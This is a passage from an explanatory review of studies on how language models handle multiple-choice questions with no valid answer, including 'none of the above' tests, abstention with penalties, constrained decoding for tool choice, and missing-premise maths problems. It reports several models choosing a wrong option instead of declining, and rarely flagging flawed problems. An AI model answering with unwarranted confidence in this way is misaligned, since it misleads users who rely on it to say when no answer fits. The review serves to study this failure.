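| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 97.3% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |

These models could do the addition, so most of the failures came from following the instruction. When Góral and colleagues removed the instruction for four models, rejection increased. The instruction's wording also mattered. On one set of sums, Llama 3.1 405B passed 42.5% of the time with the original instruction, but 80.2% of the time on average across six versions of it.

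Some of these replies were arguably not mistakes, because a model told to choose regardless is following the user's instructions when it answers with a letter. People also answer trick questions. In a parallel test, 50 participants caught an average of only two out of three.

Later studies avoided this problem by giving models a valid way to decline. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found that 28 models performed 30–50% worse when "none of the above" was the correct answer. The drop was smaller in mathematics, at 14.6%.

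In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) ran a similar test on newer models in October 2026. They removed the correct option from each of 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions and told the models to reply ABSTAIN if no option was valid. A correct answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1, and abstaining would earn nothing.

| Model | Accuracy with the correct option present | Chose a wrong option after its removal | Same, on questions it had always solved |
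|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three earlier runs, so lack of knowledge explains few of the failures. Some could have occurred because a remaining option was arguably correct, although Kim and Jung filtered the questions to reduce this.

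Changing the penalty for a wrong answer from half a point to two points made little difference. This is a weak test of whether penalties matter, because a correct answer was worth so much more than the penalty. Choosing an option raises the expected score when the model's confidence in it is above 11% at the lowest penalty and 33% at the highest. Telling models that there might be no valid option had a much larger effect. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, it cut wrong choices on previously solved questions from 31.2%, when the prompt stated only the penalty, to 9.1%.

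Constrained decoding, which forces a model to choose from a list of options, can make rejection rarer even when the list includes a way to decline. *Repair, Not Improvement* (Lee, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters in English and Korean. The models had to choose a software tool for each request, or "None" if no tool was suitable. Compared with free replies, constrained decoding reduced the rate of correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 percentage points. It also made models better at choosing a tool when one was suitable, so a test with only valid requests would have shown only the improvement.

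Part of the loss came from cutting replies short. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping after one line lowered the rate of correct "None" answers by 20 points, and restricting the choice of words then raised it by 19.5 points. Most of the added correct answers replaced replies with no readable answer, so they are weak evidence of better judgement.

Some newer systems return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three of these "decision models" lists with no correct option. Two of them, Jev and Liquid d1, chose an option every time, with an average top probability between 0.49 and 0.87. The probabilities must add up to 1 even when every option is wrong, so a high probability means only that the model rated one option above the others. A developer could add "none of these" to the list, but results with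 ordinary language models suggest that the models would not always choose it when they should.

Masking cannot explain the failures on mathematics problems with a missing premise. Fan and colleagues' models replied in ordinary prose and could have objected, but DeepSeek-R1 still rejected only 16.5% of the GSM8K problems with a figure removed.
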